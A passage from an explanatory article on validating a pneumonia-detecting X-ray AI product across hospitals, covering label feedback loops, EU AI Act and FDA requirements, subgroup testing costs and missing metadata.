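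The original product avoids most of this because later treatment can't change whether the patient had pneumonia when the film was taken. A scan several days into a course of antibiotics could still miss the pneumonia, though. A radiologist who has seen the alarm may also be more likely to report pneumonia. If the hospital takes its labels from those reports, the product will seem to improve, so at least some radiologists should label films without seeing its output.

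### What regulators require

European and American regulators already ask for parts of this procedure. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats many medical AI devices as high-risk and requires their training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and reflective of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting of use. It also requires appropriate accuracy throughout a system's life, monitoring after sale, and safeguards against feedback loops in systems that keep learning. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for products such as medical devices until August 2028 at the latest.

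The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends that makers describe the intended patients and setting, test on data that represent them, and report results for subgroups. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of such devices in real use and how to respond when that performance drifts.

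These rules cover the target, the data and monitoring. They don't require a maker to list which mechanisms may change, or to report results for cases where a known cue and the diagnosis disagree. The imagined product could meet a requirement for representative data, because the 1,000 patients at the third hospital represent its emergency department perfectly and the overall score is still 84%. Subgroup results would expose the weakness only if someone grouped them by type of machine.

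### Cost and missing records

A hospital may not have the staff or records for all this. To find the 40 patients in the table who had pneumonia and could stand, it would have to diagnose 760 standing patients. It could instead use standing patients whom its doctors diagnosed with pneumonia within a week of the X-ray, which takes little work but leaves out the cases that everyone missed. Forty such patients are enough to reveal a serious problem, since a detection rate of 40% would have a confidence interval of about 25% to 57%, far below the 95% detection rate for patients X-rayed in bed.

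Missing records are harder to work around. Image files often record the machine but seldom the stage of care. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest predicting missing attributes from the images, but even fairly accurate predictions can hide a failure. If a program misidentified the machine for 10% of films, the group it labeled "standing" would include 16 of the pneumonia patients X-rayed in bed, and the product's detection rate in that group would appear to be 57% instead of 40%. Checking the labels by hand for the few dozen patients with pneumonia would remove most of this error.

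The diagram also shows which checks a hospital can skip. If the third hospital has the same machines and labelling rules as the first two, it can concentrate on prevalence and on the patients who never had a scan. Butler and colleagues caution that some important changes, such as new workflows or policy targets, may be hard to capture in any formal model. But staff usually know when these changes happen. A dated log of new equipment, software updates and changes in admission or labelling rules would be easy to keep, and it might show immediately whether the alarms in January rose with the flu season or with the new detector.
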